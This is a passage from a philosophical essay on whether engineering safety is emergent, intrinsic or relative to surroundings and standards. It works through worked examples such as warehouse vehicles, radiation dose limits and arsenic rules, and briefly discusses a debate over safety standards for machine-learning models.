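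The village example puts a plant's safety in the bottom row of the table, and the batch reactor example puts it in the right-hand column. Safety can be in both, as the pendulum's frequency is, so the table does not show that it belongs in only one row or column.

A plant may be unsafe both intrinsically and extrinsically. Figdor, in *What's the Use of an Intrinsic Property?*, argues that philosophers should ask how a particular thing has a property, instead of sorting properties into two exclusive kinds. Her main examples are evaluative. A person can be loved both by herself and by others, so she can have value in both ways. Likewise, a plant's fumes may threaten both its operators and a nearby village. If the operators count as part of the plant and the standards stay fixed, moving the village away would remove the extrinsic danger and leave the intrinsic one.

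### Whether emergent properties must be intrinsic

A critic could still argue that safety is relational and not emergent, because emergent properties have to be intrinsic to the whole. Some philosophers do define emergence, or something close to it, this way.

The clearest case is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Holism and Nonseparability in Physics*, which discusses property holism, the view that some wholes have properties that the properties of their parts do not determine. The entry's careful version applies only to the *intrinsic* physical properties of wholes, and it limits which facts about the parts can count as determining them. Without that limit, those facts could include that the parts compose exactly this whole, with all its properties, and the parts would trivially determine every property of the whole.

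The restriction on the whole's properties prevents the opposite kind of triviality. Without it, every pile of bricks would be an example of holism, because facts about the bricks and how they are stacked do not determine the pile's weight. Weight also depends on gravity, so the same pile would weigh less on the Moon.

In *Monism: The Priority of the Whole* (2010), Schaffer describes an emergent property as one that is not fixed by the intrinsic properties of a thing's parts and the fundamental relations between them. Taken literally, this counts the weight of the pile, an extrinsic property, as emergent. Schaffer presumably does not intend that, because his example is a property he calls intrinsic, the total spin of a pair of entangled electrons. Spin is a quantum property, and the pair's total spin can be zero even though neither electron has a definite spin of its own.

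C. D. Broad, a leading emergentist of the 1920s, reached much the same requirement, though the passages quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* don't use the word "intrinsic". He held that nobody could deduce an emergent property from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other kinds of whole, but that whenever the same elements are combined in the same proportions and relations, the whole has the property. A perfect duplicate would therefore always have it. The title of a paper by Kim, *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, combines the same two ideas, since a supervenient property cannot differ unless its base differs, even if nobody can deduce it from that base.

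If the plant is the whole, its safety is not emergent in Broad's sense, because an identical plant may be safe in one valley and unsafe in another. This supports the bold conclusion, but only for a sense of "emergent" that engineers rarely need. Wimsatt's conditions do not require an emergent property to be intrinsic. Even under Broad's definition, the duplicate test does not rule out a narrower claim, for example that the plant's tendency to overheat after a particular sequence of signals is emergent. However, nothing about the batch reactor suggests that its overheating was impossible to deduce.

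Another response is to choose a larger whole. *Holism and emergent properties*, a web page on systems thinking, describes the flexing of the Tacoma Narrows bridge in the wind as more accurately a property of the bridge and wind interacting than of the bridge alone. An engineer could similarly treat the plant, the wind and the village as one system. Their relations would then be internal to the system, and a perfect copy of it would include them. But the safety would then belong to the whole valley, and the claim that the *plant's* safety is emergent would still need a separate defence.

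## How safety depends on surroundings and use

The second step of the objection is that a system's safety can change while its parts and their interactions stay the same. Leveson's gun example is the simplest case, because the only relevant difference between the desert and the mall is who might be in the bullet's path. Safety in her example also depends on how people use the gun, since she specifies that the person in the desert points it away from themselves. Someone who aimed at their own foot there would not be safe.

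Leveson's claim that reliability doesn't depend on context is too strong, because a gun full of sand may jam. Her own definitions of reliability, including an earlier one that Ladkin quotes, specify the operating conditions, and *Engineering a Safer World* explains why. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, we don't say that the brakes failed, because they weren't designed to stop a car in so short a distance.

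Crnkovic and colleagues treat the reliability of software as dependent on use. Engineers calculate or measure it for a particular usage profile, which describes how people use the program, and must repeat this if the profile changes. If a program fails once in a million times when printing a file and once in a thousand times when importing one, someone who imports files in 1% of operations will see about 11 failures per million operations, while someone who imports files half the time will see about 500 with the same code.

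Leveson can be read more charitably, because a statement of reliability normally includes the conditions and so stays true when the component moves. A pump that averages 10,000 hours between failures in clean water still has that property when someone installs it in seawater, though it may soon fail there. People who call something safe usually leave the conditions out, so part of the contrast comes from how engineers state the two properties. But the gun example does show a real difference, because the mall changes what the bullet may hit without changing how the gun works.

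### The same vehicle at two sites

A calculation shows how large the effect of surroundings can be. Suppose a driverless warehouse vehicle makes an unplanned movement once in 10,000 hours on average, and injures one person whenever this happens with someone within reach. Then:

injuries per hour = unplanned movements per hour × share of the time that someone is within reach

At a quiet site, someone is within reach 0.1% of the time, so the vehicle causes one injury in 10 million hours. At a busy site, someone is within reach 50% of the time, and the same vehicle causes one injury in 20,000 hours, 500 times the rate. If each site runs 20 vehicles for 2,000 hours a year, there will be, on average, one injury every 250 years at the quiet site and two every year at the busy one. To be as safe as the quiet site, the busy site would need vehicles that made an unplanned movement only once in 5 million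 hours.

The factor of 500 doesn't show how the vehicle's parts produce the unplanned movements. They might come from two motor controllers that occasionally send false commands, one 6 times in 100,000 hours and the other 4 times. The rates add up to 10 in 100,000, or one in 10,000, so the danger from the whole is the sum of the dangers from the parts. Alternatively, both controllers might always send correct commands, but the vehicle might lurch when two of these commands arrive in an unlucky order. An engineer who tested each controller separately would then find nothing wrong, as with the valves of the batch reactor. Moving either version of the vehicle to the busy site makes injuries 500 times as frequent, so somebody who knows only the increase can't tell whether the parts add up or interact, which is the point of step 5 of the objection.

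The multiplication is valid only if the vehicle is no more likely to lurch when someone is near, which may not be true of real vehicles. If this one tends to lurch while a worker is clearing dirt from its sensor, one in ten of its unplanned movements at the quiet site might happen with someone within reach. The injury rate there would then be one per 100,000 hours, a hundred times the earlier figure. This version is a less clear example for step 2, because the worker now affects how the vehicle's parts behave.

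### What an engineer needs to know to predict a property

Crnkovic and colleagues give a formula for each of their five types of property, which makes these dependencies easier to compare. The formulas below slightly simplify their notation. An "assembly", A, is any set of interacting components, c₁ to cₙ.

A *directly composable* property of an assembly depends only on the same property of its components:

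P(A) = f(P(c₁), …, P(cₙ))

For instance, components that use 40, 60 and 100 kilobytes of memory can make a program that uses 200 kilobytes. The function f doesn't have to be a sum, so this class is wider than Wimsatt's aggregates.

An *architecture-related* property also depends on the software architecture, SA, which is the way the designers have arranged the components:

P(A) = f(P(c₁), …, P(cₙ), SA)

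The paper's example is the time a web application takes per transaction, ax + bx/y + cy, where x is the number of clients, y is the number of threads working in parallel on the server, and a, b and c are constants. More threads shorten the queue for the server but delay each other at the database. With 100 clients and constants of 1, 4 and 1 milliseconds, a transaction takes 150 milliseconds with 10 threads, 140 with 20 and 150 again with 40. The time is shortest with √(bx/c) threads, which is 20 here. The designers can therefore speed up the application by changing the number of threads, without improving any single component.

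A *derived* property depends on several different properties of the components, P₁ to Pₖ:

P(A) = f(P₁(c₁), …, P₁(cₙ), …, Pₖ(c₁), …, Pₖ(cₙ))

Response time can belong to this class. Suppose one task needs 5 milliseconds of processor time but has to give way to an urgent task that needs 2 milliseconds and starts every 6. In the worst case, the urgent task runs first, the slower one runs for 4 milliseconds, the urgent one interrupts it for another 2, and the slower one finishes after 9 milliseconds. To calculate this, an engineer has to know how long both tasks run and how often the urgent one starts. The "emerging" properties in this class are those that matter for the whole but are not visible in any component.

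A *usage-dependent* property also depends on the usage profile, U:

P(A, U) = f(P(c₁, U′₁), …, P(cₙ, U′ₙ))

Each U′ is the profile that a component experiences when people use the whole system as U describes. Reliability is the paper's example. A component's developers may have to guess U′ for systems that don't exist yet.

An *environment-context* property depends on the state of the environment, C, as well. The authors now write S, for system, instead of A, because the property no longer belongs to the assembly alone:

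P(S, U, C) = f(P(c₁, U′₁), …, P(cₙ, U′ₙ), C)

The safety of the vehicle fits this formula, with C as the share of time that someone is within reach. Adding C doesn't remove the components from the formula. An engineer can test for dependence on the environment by changing C and keeping everything else fixed, but testing for emergence requires looking at how f combines the components. The same function can pass both tests or only one.

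The authors' eight real examples of properties that belong to more than one class are:

| Example | Directly composable | Architecture-related | Derived ("emerging") | Usage-dependent | Environment-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalability | yes | yes | | | |
| Timeliness | | yes | yes | | |
| Reliability | | yes | | yes | |
| Security (first entry) | | | | yes | yes |
| Responsiveness | yes | yes | | yes | |
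| Security (second entry) | | yes | yes | yes | |
| Safety | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Cost | yes | yes | yes | | yes |

The table supports step 4 of the objection. It classes timeliness as "emerging" but not as dependent on use or environment, while the first entry for security depends on both without being "emerging". Reliability depends on use but not on the environment, which supports about half of Leveson's position. Safety is "emerging" and depends on both use and environment, so the table supports the objection's weaker conclusion but not its stronger one.

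The table gives only limited support to either side. "Emerging" here means only that a property is not visible in the components, which is closer to the earlier point about needing a word like "collision" than to Leveson's point about analyses that cannot be combined. The paper is also inconsistent. It says that a derived property cannot be directly composable, but marks cost as both. It also rules out properties that are both directly composable and usage-dependent, but lists responsiveness as one. The introduction says that safety results partly from the system's architecture, but the table does not mark architecture for safety. This omission is unfortunate because architecture is the category that has most to do with how parts fit together. The batch reactor suggests that the introduction is right.

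### "Safe" as short for "safe in E"

The main reply to step 2 is that "safe" is an abbreviation. A manufacturer who calls a vehicle safe means that it is safe in environments of some kind, E. For the warehouse vehicle, E might be the sites where someone is within reach at most 0.1% of the time, and "safe" might mean causing fewer than one injury in a million hours. The vehicle at the quiet site is then safe in E. So is the vehicle at the busy site, because it too would cause only one injury in 10 million hours if someone moved it to a quiet site. Since both vehicles are safe in E, even though they differed in whether they were safe, "safe in E" seems to be intrinsic by the duplicate test.

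The same reasoning applies to Mühlberg's processor. If a chip computes correctly at up to 35°C, so does an identical chip, whether it is in Ethiopia or Belgium.

Defenders of the reply don't have to settle on one set of surroundings E. They can point to the vehicle's safety profile, which gives its injury rate for any site. If someone is within reach for a fraction q of the time, the vehicle causes q/10,000 injuries an hour. Every perfect copy has the same profile, and only the value of q depends on the site. But "safe in E" must also specify a standard. If a regulator started to demand fewer than one injury in 100 million hours, the vehicle could stop being "safe in E" without any change in the vehicle or in E.

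Philosophers call such properties dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break if someone strikes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions, many philosophers have accepted that all dispositions are intrinsic. David Lewis held that perfect duplicates have the same dispositions as long as they are subject to the same laws of nature. The laws matter because a copy of the glass might bend and spring back under different laws. Engineers can take the laws for granted, so if Lewis is right, "safe in E" is intrinsic in every sense that matters to them.

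### Extrinsic dispositions

The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions are extrinsic. One example in this debate, from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key that can open his front door. If he changes the lock, the key loses this power without itself changing.

The encyclopedia describes George Molnar's answer, which is much like the reply about E. Molnar holds that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, and that the key keeps this disposition after Shoemaker changes his lock. McKitrick thinks this answer fails, and adds other examples, including weight, visibility and vulnerability.

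The key example does show that defenders of "safe in E" must describe E carefully. "Safe in Ethiopia" refers to a particular place, just as "opens Shoemaker's front door" refers to a particular door. If Ethiopia's climate gets hotter, a chip can stop being safe there even though the chip hasn't changed. "Safe at up to 35°C" doesn't have this problem. Safety is intrinsic only if E is a kind of environment that engineers could describe without naming a particular place.

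Vulnerability is a harder case for the reply, and it is close to safety because it also concerns harm. If a town demolishes the flood wall protecting a house, the house becomes vulnerable to flooding, although the house itself hasn't changed. The owner wants to know whether the house is vulnerable now, and that depends on the wall. Someone could answer, in Molnar's way, that the house was always vulnerable to flooding *without a wall* and still is, which is true but doesn't tell the owner whether it is vulnerable now.

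Safety is similar. A worker at the busy site wants to know whether the vehicle is safe there. Hearing that it is safe in E helps little unless the worker also knows that the site belongs to E. Safety in E may well be intrinsic to the vehicle, but whether the vehicle is in E always depends on its surroundings. The reply therefore divides safety into an intrinsic part and an extrinsic part, and step 2 remains true of safety in the ordinary sense.

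In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) rejects McKitrick's definition of an extrinsic disposition and disputes her six examples. He argues that his own definition is simpler, is consistent with Lewis's and McKitrick's definitions of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", and agrees with the intuition that an object would still have its dispositions if nothing else existed. The intuition is convincing for a fragile glass, but it only partly supports the view that the vehicle's safety is intrinsic. A vehicle alone in the universe would still injure someone who appeared next to it at the wrong moment, so it keeps its profile. But when people ask whether a vehicle is safe, they also mean whether it is endangering anybody, and this one isn't.

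It may not matter much for the objection whether McKitrick or Park is right, because neither view makes dependence on surroundings evidence of emergence. If McKitrick is right that weight is an extrinsic disposition, an extrinsic disposition can also be a plain sum of the parts' contributions. If Park is right, the vehicle's profile is intrinsic, but it could still come from two controllers whose false commands simply add up.

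The reply does give defenders of emergence a better place to look for it. Broad's definition requires an emergent property to be intrinsic, and the safety profile is intrinsic even though safety at a site is not. Contessa (2010), in *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?*, distinguishes the claim that all dispositions are intrinsic from the claim that their causal bases are. A causal basis is whatever in the thing is responsible for the behaviour, such as the glass's microscopic structure. The danger to workers at the busy site depends on the site, but its basis in the vehicle may lie entirely in how two controllers work together. To find out, engineers would have to examine the controllers rather than compare the two sites.

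### Who is nearby, and what protects them

E has to describe people as well as places. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) notes that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other and produce the response together. For example, peanut dust from a bakery tends to harm people with a peanut allergy, and those people tend to react to the dust. If an allergic family moves in next door, the bakery becomes less safe even if the number of neighbours stays the same, so counting the people within reach is not enough.

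A safeguard can be part of the machine or part of E. Suppose the manufacturer fits the vehicle with a sensor that cuts the motor in time on 99% of the occasions when the vehicle lurches near someone. At the busy site, injuries fall from 5 in 100,000 hours to 5 in 10 million. The site's managers could get the same reduction by installing equally effective sensors along the walls instead, but only the onboard sensor would go with the vehicle if they sold it.

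Philosophers discuss a similar puzzle about fragility. Sungho Choi imagines an object with the same microscopic structure as a fragile glass, but with another intrinsic property that would remove that structure if the object were struck. Choi argues that the object is not fragile, although several philosophers disagree. By the same reasoning, a vehicle with a perfect sensor on board would not be dangerous, while one that relied on equipment on the walls would be a dangerous vehicle in a well-protected place. This usage seems sensible, and it means that the manufacturer of a vehicle without an onboard sensor has to include the wall equipment in the description of E.

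### When nobody can list E completely

The reply works best when engineers can specify E, which is difficult partly because conditions combine. Leveson points out that brakes may be effective at lower speeds and in other conditions, yet not stop a car in time at 100 miles per hour on a wet road. Suppose the driver has 150 metres in which to stop, and ignore reaction time. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second on a dry road, it stops from 100 miles per hour in about 143 metres. If they slow it by only 4 on a wet road, it stops from 30 miles per hour in about 22 metres but from 100 in about 250. An engineer who tested the brakes at high speed on a dry road and at low speed on a wet one would pass them in both tests and miss the dangerous combination. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent produce more than a million combinations.

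A safety claim can include the condition "in standard conditions". Philosophers sometimes add a similar clause to their accounts of dispositions, to exclude cases where something interferes. The clause is useful if people can say independently which conditions are standard. If it only means "conditions in which nothing goes wrong", it makes everything safe, including a gun fired in a mall where the bullet misses everyone.

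The vehicle's profile is intrinsic even if the list is incomplete. Two identical chips will both make errors at 60°C, whether or not anyone has thought to test them at that temperature. But an incomplete list limits how much anyone can know about the profile, and so how much a manufacturer can reasonably promise.

The *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, shows how a ship can end up in conditions its operators know less well. *Engineering a Safer World* recounts that the ship was not on its normal route. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit that type of ship and could not reach the upper car deck at high spring tides, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep when the ship left, and the captain could not see the doors. Water flooded the car deck,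 and 193 people died.

A few years earlier, one of the *Herald*'s sister ships had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without trouble. The accident report suggested that if the *Herald* had been going slower than 18 knots, and not in shallow water, people on the car deck would probably have had time to notice the open doors and close them. The sister ship's safe arrival therefore didn't show that such ships could survive sailing with open doors, since the outcome also depended on how fast the ship was used and how deep the surrounding water was. The accident isn't a pure example of step 2, however, because the berth led the crew to change the state of the ship itself.

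Leveson makes the general point that success gives people evidence only about the conditions they have already met. For example, hospital procedures that worked against most viruses were less effective against Covid-19. Crnkovic and colleagues show that engineers can still reuse an old result if the new usage profile lies entirely within the old one. The property will then stay between its old lowest and highest values, but its average may be different. The same reasoning applies to environments. Suppose the manufacturer tests the vehicle at a site where someone is within reach 50% of the time by day and 0.1% by night. If the vehicle runs equally by day and night, it causes an average of about 2.5 injuries per 100,000 hours. A customer who runs it only by day should expect 5, which is twice the average but no worse than the worst case in the test. A customer whose workers are within reach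 80% of the time has no such guarantee and should expect 8.

Engineers also have to check that a system stays within the conditions they assumed. Leveson includes this in the safety work that continues after a system enters service. At the quiet warehouse, this would mean tracking how often people are within reach of the vehicles. If that gradually rose from 0.1% to 2% of the time, the vehicles would cause 2 injuries in a million hours and no longer meet the standard of fewer than one. But with 20 vehicles, there would still be only about one injury every 12 years on average, so the managers could easily go a decade without an accident that alerted them to the problem.

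## How safety depends on standards

Deciding whether the warehouse vehicle is "safe in E" requires a description of E and a standard that covers both losses and tolerable risk. Safety is norm-relative, meaning that it can change when either part of the standard changes, even if the vehicle, the site and the workers stay the same.

### Which outcomes count as losses

In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson (2006) asks what a designed object should be safe against, using bridges as an example. People normally hold a bridge's designers responsible if it collapses. But people also climb on the arches, dive into the water, throw things at passing ships, commit crimes in the dark corners and jump to kill themselves. Hansson sees arguments for and against including these dangers in "safe design", since designers can often solve problems that later users cannot, but can't foresee every misuse.

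The choice of which deaths to count can matter more than the engineering. Suppose a bridge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing in any year, and a collapse would kill 20 people. Collapses then kill an average of 0.002 people a year. If one person a year also jumps to their death, a council that counts suicides as well as collapses will put the bridge's yearly toll about 500 times higher than a council that counts only collapses, even though both have done the arithmetic correctly.

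Definitions of safety differ in which losses they count. The current edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Leveson also counts failed missions as losses, and gives the example of designers who must prevent a Mars rover from sending back incorrect information. Incorrect information need not injure anyone or damage anything, so Guide 51 would not treat it as a safety matter. Leveson would if the people who paid for the rover listed it among their losses.

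The language people speak affects which dangers they list. English-speaking engineers usually separate safety from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. Chinese computer scientists have long used one word, *anquan*, for both, and Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, proposes giving security its own word. Zhao's example is a self-driving car whose engineers have dealt with every hazard they identified, but whose software an attacker could alter through a false update. Reviewers who ask only about *anquan* may check the list of hazards and never ask about attackers.

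### How much risk is tolerable

William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) gives the best-known definition of safety in terms of acceptable risk, which is that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. *Public safety*, a Physics Today editorial about the book from the same year, concluded that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk, and that the public or its representatives must then decide whether the thing is safe.

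Taken literally, the definition allows something to count as safe because people don't know its risks. If a buyer wrongly believes that a vehicle lurches once in 10 million hours, and finds that acceptable, the vehicle counts as safe until the buyer learns that it lurches once in 10,000 hours. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger avoided this problem in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* by asking whether people *would* accept the risks if they fully knew them. Safety then depends on the real risks and on people's values, but not on their mistaken beliefs about the risks.

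The 2014 edition of Guide 51 defines safety in terms of tolerable risk, the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". ISO/IEC (1990) had already defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. The 2014 edition remains in force but has been under periodic review since October 2024.

The guide also lists cost effectiveness as a factor that can determine what is tolerable, and calls for a review of the tolerable level when new technology makes improvements affordable. So a product can stop being safe because of somebody else's invention. Suppose the sensor that prevents 99% of the vehicle's injuries costs £50,000, and society tolerates vehicles without one. If the price falls to £50, society may stop tolerating them, even though they lurch no more often than before.

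Elsewhere the guide explains "safe" as protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, which reintroduces the problem of ignorance. By that wording, asbestos insulation was safe until people recognised what its fibres do to the lungs. The formal definition avoids this because it compares the risk itself with what society accepts.

Philosophers have objected that acceptability takes benefits into account, while safety does not. Suppose an operation kills one patient in five, but every patient would die without it. The risk is acceptable, but few surgeons would call the operation safe. Guide 51 treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, so this case is hard to describe in its terms. The objection seems right about ordinary speech. But a regulator deciding what risk to permit from a chemical plant will always weigh the plant's benefits, and official uses of "safe" usually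 follow such decisions.

In 2006, Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson distinguished an absolute concept of safety, on which a safe thing has no risk, from a relative one, on which its risk is low enough. Engineers mostly need the relative concept. But they argued that if risk means expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity), even relative safety involves more than low risk, because it also depends on how well people know the probability.

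In *Safe Design*, Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder who presents plans for an unsinkable ship, with a calculation showing that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong.

The same applies to the warehouse vehicle, for which the standard is fewer than one injury in a million hours. One manufacturer has records of 50 injuries in 500 million hours, or one in 10 million. Another manufacturer's engineers calculate the same rate for a new design, but its vehicles have run for only 100,000 hours, with no injuries. Even if the true rate were as high as one injury in 33,000 hours, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in that time. A regulator who asks for good evidence will pass only the older design, even though the best estimates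 are equal. The standard therefore includes how sure people have to be, and this too can change while the machine stays the same.

Regulators may also set the required level of safety low. Koopman (2025), an engineer who works on self-driving cars, notes that the car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which he takes to mean not dangerous enough for a recall. He compares this to calling food "non-toxic" when people want it to be edible.

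### Leveson's absolute definition

Leveson would rather keep tolerance out of the definition. She uses the wording of the American defence standard MIL-STD-882, which has defined safety since 1969 as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Engineers can then measure how close they come to this ideal. She says there is "no relativity" in such definitions, meaning, for example, that they don't depend on the cost of reducing losses.

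She criticizes the British phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Someone has to decide what is reasonable, and an owner who profits from a plant may judge this differently from someone the plant could injure. People may also judge differently when the victim is a relative rather than a stranger. She thinks calling something safe may be misleading when it still has significant potential for losses. She suggests that few people would call their bank account secure if it had only two break-ins a month.

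The bank analogy is weaker than it looks because nobody would tolerate two break-ins a month. Most people would call an account secure and leave their money there if it were broken into once every 10,000 years on average, so they do accept some rate of break-ins, though a very low one.

The physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) called some questions "trans-scientific" because people can state them in scientific terms but science cannot answer them. Leveson applies the term to "how safe is safe enough?" and "what is reasonably practicable?", since the answers depend on people's values.

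Leveson's use of "trans-scientific" stretches the term a little. In the passage she quotes, Weinberg applies it to questions of fact, such as whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate of mice by half a percent. He reckoned that answering this would take about eight billion mice. An experiment that large could settle the question, but it couldn't establish how many extra mutations people should accept. Leveson still seems right that engineers cannot answer this second kind of question as engineers, though for a different reason than in Weinberg's example, where the obstacle is the size of the experiment.

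The harder problem for her is that the absolute definition is partly relative. She restates it as freedom from losses "defined as important to the system stakeholders", but stakeholders may disagree about which losses count, just as owners and neighbours disagree about what is reasonable. If a fishing club persuades the other stakeholders to count dead fish as a loss, a plant that kills fish stops being safe by her definition, even though its discharge hasn't changed.

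Measuring how far a system is from the ideal also depends on standards. Leveson observes that hospitals face two conflicting hazards: patients may receive a treatment that harms them or fail to receive one they need. Suppose one policy leads to 2 deaths a year from treatment and 10 from lack of it, while another leads to 6 and 5. If all deaths count equally, the second policy is closer to the ideal, with 11 deaths against 12. But if stakeholders think a death caused by treatment is twice as bad, the first policy is closer, with a score of 14 against 17.

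She is also inconsistent about the ideal. Probably nothing meets her definition of safety as freedom from conditions that *can* cause losses, and in her account of engineering practice she accepts that "nothing is absolutely safe". But a page after adopting that definition, she counts a system as safe when no losses occur. By that test, the gun in the mall is safe whenever its bullet misses. She avoids this problem by saying that engineers don't call systems safe or unsafe at all and talk about hazards and losses instead.

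The everyday use of "safe" fits her idea of a distance from an ideal better than the idea of an all-or-nothing property. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) found that people often use comparative forms such as "safer", and took this as evidence against absolute readings. This doesn't count against an ideal that things can approach, since one line can be straighter than another even if no line is perfectly straight.

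Leveson still treats safety as relative, but mostly in a different place. She removes cost from the definition and leaves it in decisions about how far to pursue safety, while stakeholders' values still shape the list of losses. The advantage is that relaxing a standard cannot count as an improvement. If a regulator doubles the permitted risk, a plant that was unsafe under Guide 51 may immediately become safe, but under Leveson's definition it is no closer to the ideal. Guide 51 also addresses the risk of misleading people. It advises against using "safe" as a description where it adds nothing, and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

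### The same risk to a worker and a neighbour

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has put numbers on tolerable risk. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the usual scheme of three regions: unacceptable risks at the top, broadly acceptable risks at the bottom, and between them risks that are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable. Industry widely takes its figures from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which sets the upper boundary at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk. Below about 1 in a million, a risk is broadly acceptable for both groups.

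Suppose a storeman at a chemical plant and a neighbour each have a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of dying because of the plant, or about a 2% chance over 40 years. The storeman's risk is half the limit for workers, so it can be tolerable if the company cannot reasonably reduce it further. The neighbour's risk is five times the limit for the public, so it is unacceptable. The same risk is judged differently because the limits differ.

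People usually justify the higher limit for workers by saying that they choose the job and earn money from it. Guide 51 also mentions that employers can train workers and make them wear protective equipment. That helps explain why the same machine may pose less risk in a factory than in a home, but it does not justify tolerating a risk of 1 in 2,000.

The example shows that whether a risk is tolerable depends on more than its size. But the storeman and the neighbour differ in more than the standard applied to them, such as in whether they have a contract with the company. Isolating the effect of the standard requires a case where someone changes only the limit.

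### When a limit changes

Until January 2006, water suppliers in the United States could deliver water with up to 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre. The limit then fell to 10. Water with 20 micrograms per litre met the old limit but fails the new one, although someone who drinks two litres of it a day takes in the same 40 micrograms of arsenic as before.

The arsenic in this water posed the same cancer risk just before and just after the new limit took effect in January 2006, so it would be odd to say that the water went from safe to unsafe overnight. In 1999, a committee of the National Research Council had already concluded that the old limit did not protect people well enough. To that extent, the new limit reflected evidence of an existing danger.

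The Environmental Protection Agency considered an arsenic limit of 3 micrograms per litre feasible for water suppliers, but chose 10 because it judged that the benefits of going lower would not justify the costs. The limit therefore depends on a judgement about how much risk is worth removing, which the evidence did not settle. Water with 5 micrograms per litre is legal under this limit, but would fail if the agency had chosen 3.

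Radiation limits can be used to estimate roughly how much evidence and tolerance each contribute. On 1 January 2000, the yearly limits fell from 50 to 20 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) for adult workers and from 5 to 1 for the public, according to Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament. A worker who received 30 millisieverts a year was within the limit in 1999 and over it in 2000.

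The original radiation limit for workers was based on an estimate of the danger. According to King's College London's *Concepts of Risk*, data published in 1977 implied that a dose of 50 millisieverts would cause fatal cancer in about 1 person in 1,600. That was below the risk of 1 in 1,000 that regulators had already accepted for workers. Scientists then reappraised the data. Guidance from the University of Glasgow puts the average yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,300 for someone who receives 20 millisieverts every year of a working life. If risk is proportional to dose, as radiation regulators generally assume, the 1977 data implied a risk of only 1 in 4,000 for 20 millisieverts, about a third of the Glasgow figure.

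| Yearly dose | Yearly risk of death, 1977 data | Yearly risk of death, later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mSv | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 520 |
| 30 mSv | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 870 |
| 20 mSv | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,300 |

The risk limit stayed at 1 in 1,000, but the dose that met it fell. By the later estimate, the worker who received 30 millisieverts in 1999 was already over that limit, even though the law allowed the dose. The dose was just as dangerous before January 2000, but people had underestimated the risk.

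The public's limit fell further. The later estimate makes each millisievert about three times as dangerous, so new evidence alone would have lowered a limit of 5 to about 1.6, but regulators chose 1. If the workers' risk figures are applied to the public, the largest permitted risk fell from about 1 in 16,000, as estimated at the time, to 1 in 26,000. The extra reduction looks like lower tolerance for risk, although the figures are too rough to prove it.

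We can tell the two kinds of change apart by asking whether the thing would have failed the old standard if people had known all the later evidence from the start. If so, the new standard only reflects that evidence. If not, the tolerance or the list of losses has changed, and safety depends on the standard itself only in this second case. Many historical examples mix the two kinds of change, so defenders of the objection should use them carefully.

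### A metal rod without a standard

David Manheim, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that nothing can count as safe without a standard. Engineers check a system against requirements, which makes sense only if the system could fail them. A metal rod can pass or fail because its specification gives a load and a temperature range. In Manheim's view, machine-learning models have no comparable specification, so testers who look for known faults cannot establish that a model is "partly safe" or safe enough for consumers. He concludes that a model released without a standard for a stated use is unsafe.

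One commenter replied using the same example of a metal rod. If a rod meets a safety standard for its job in a car, most people would say that the same car with the same rod would be exactly as safe if nobody had written the standard. The commenter agreed that using the rod without a standard would be foolish, but a foolish choice isn't necessarily dangerous. A rod that meets a standard may also be dangerous if the standard is bad.

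Each of them is partly right. Suppose the rod breaks at a load of 12 kilonewtons, and the car never puts more than 5 on it. The rod holds whether or not a standard exists. Suppose a standard then requires a safety factor of 2, meaning a part must bear twice the largest load it will meet. Hansson reports that the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended this factor in the 1860s for parts under tension. Under this standard, the rod must bear 10 kilonewtons, so it passes. With a factor of 3, it would have to bear 15 and would fail. Changing the standard changes whether the rod passes without changing its strength.

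Whether the rod is *safe* falls between these two. Guide 51's definition requires only that people have some view about how much risk they accept, not a written standard, and drivers had such views before anyone wrote standards for cars. Manheim's argument works only if no such view exists. Even then, its conclusion is too strong, because a model that can neither pass nor fail is neither safe nor unsafe. Calling it unsafe requires an extra rule, such as treating everything as unsafe until somebody shows otherwise, which may be sensible for new technology.

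Manheim answered that his main point was about people's claims and their confidence in them. On that reading, he and the commenter hardly disagree. The rod may be strong enough even if there is no standard, but a manufacturer who says so then has little to support the claim.

### Standards and supervenience

Safety's dependence on standards is a bigger problem for the claim that safety is emergent than its dependence on surroundings. If two wholes have the same parts, fitted together in the same way, they must have the same emergent properties in Broad's sense.

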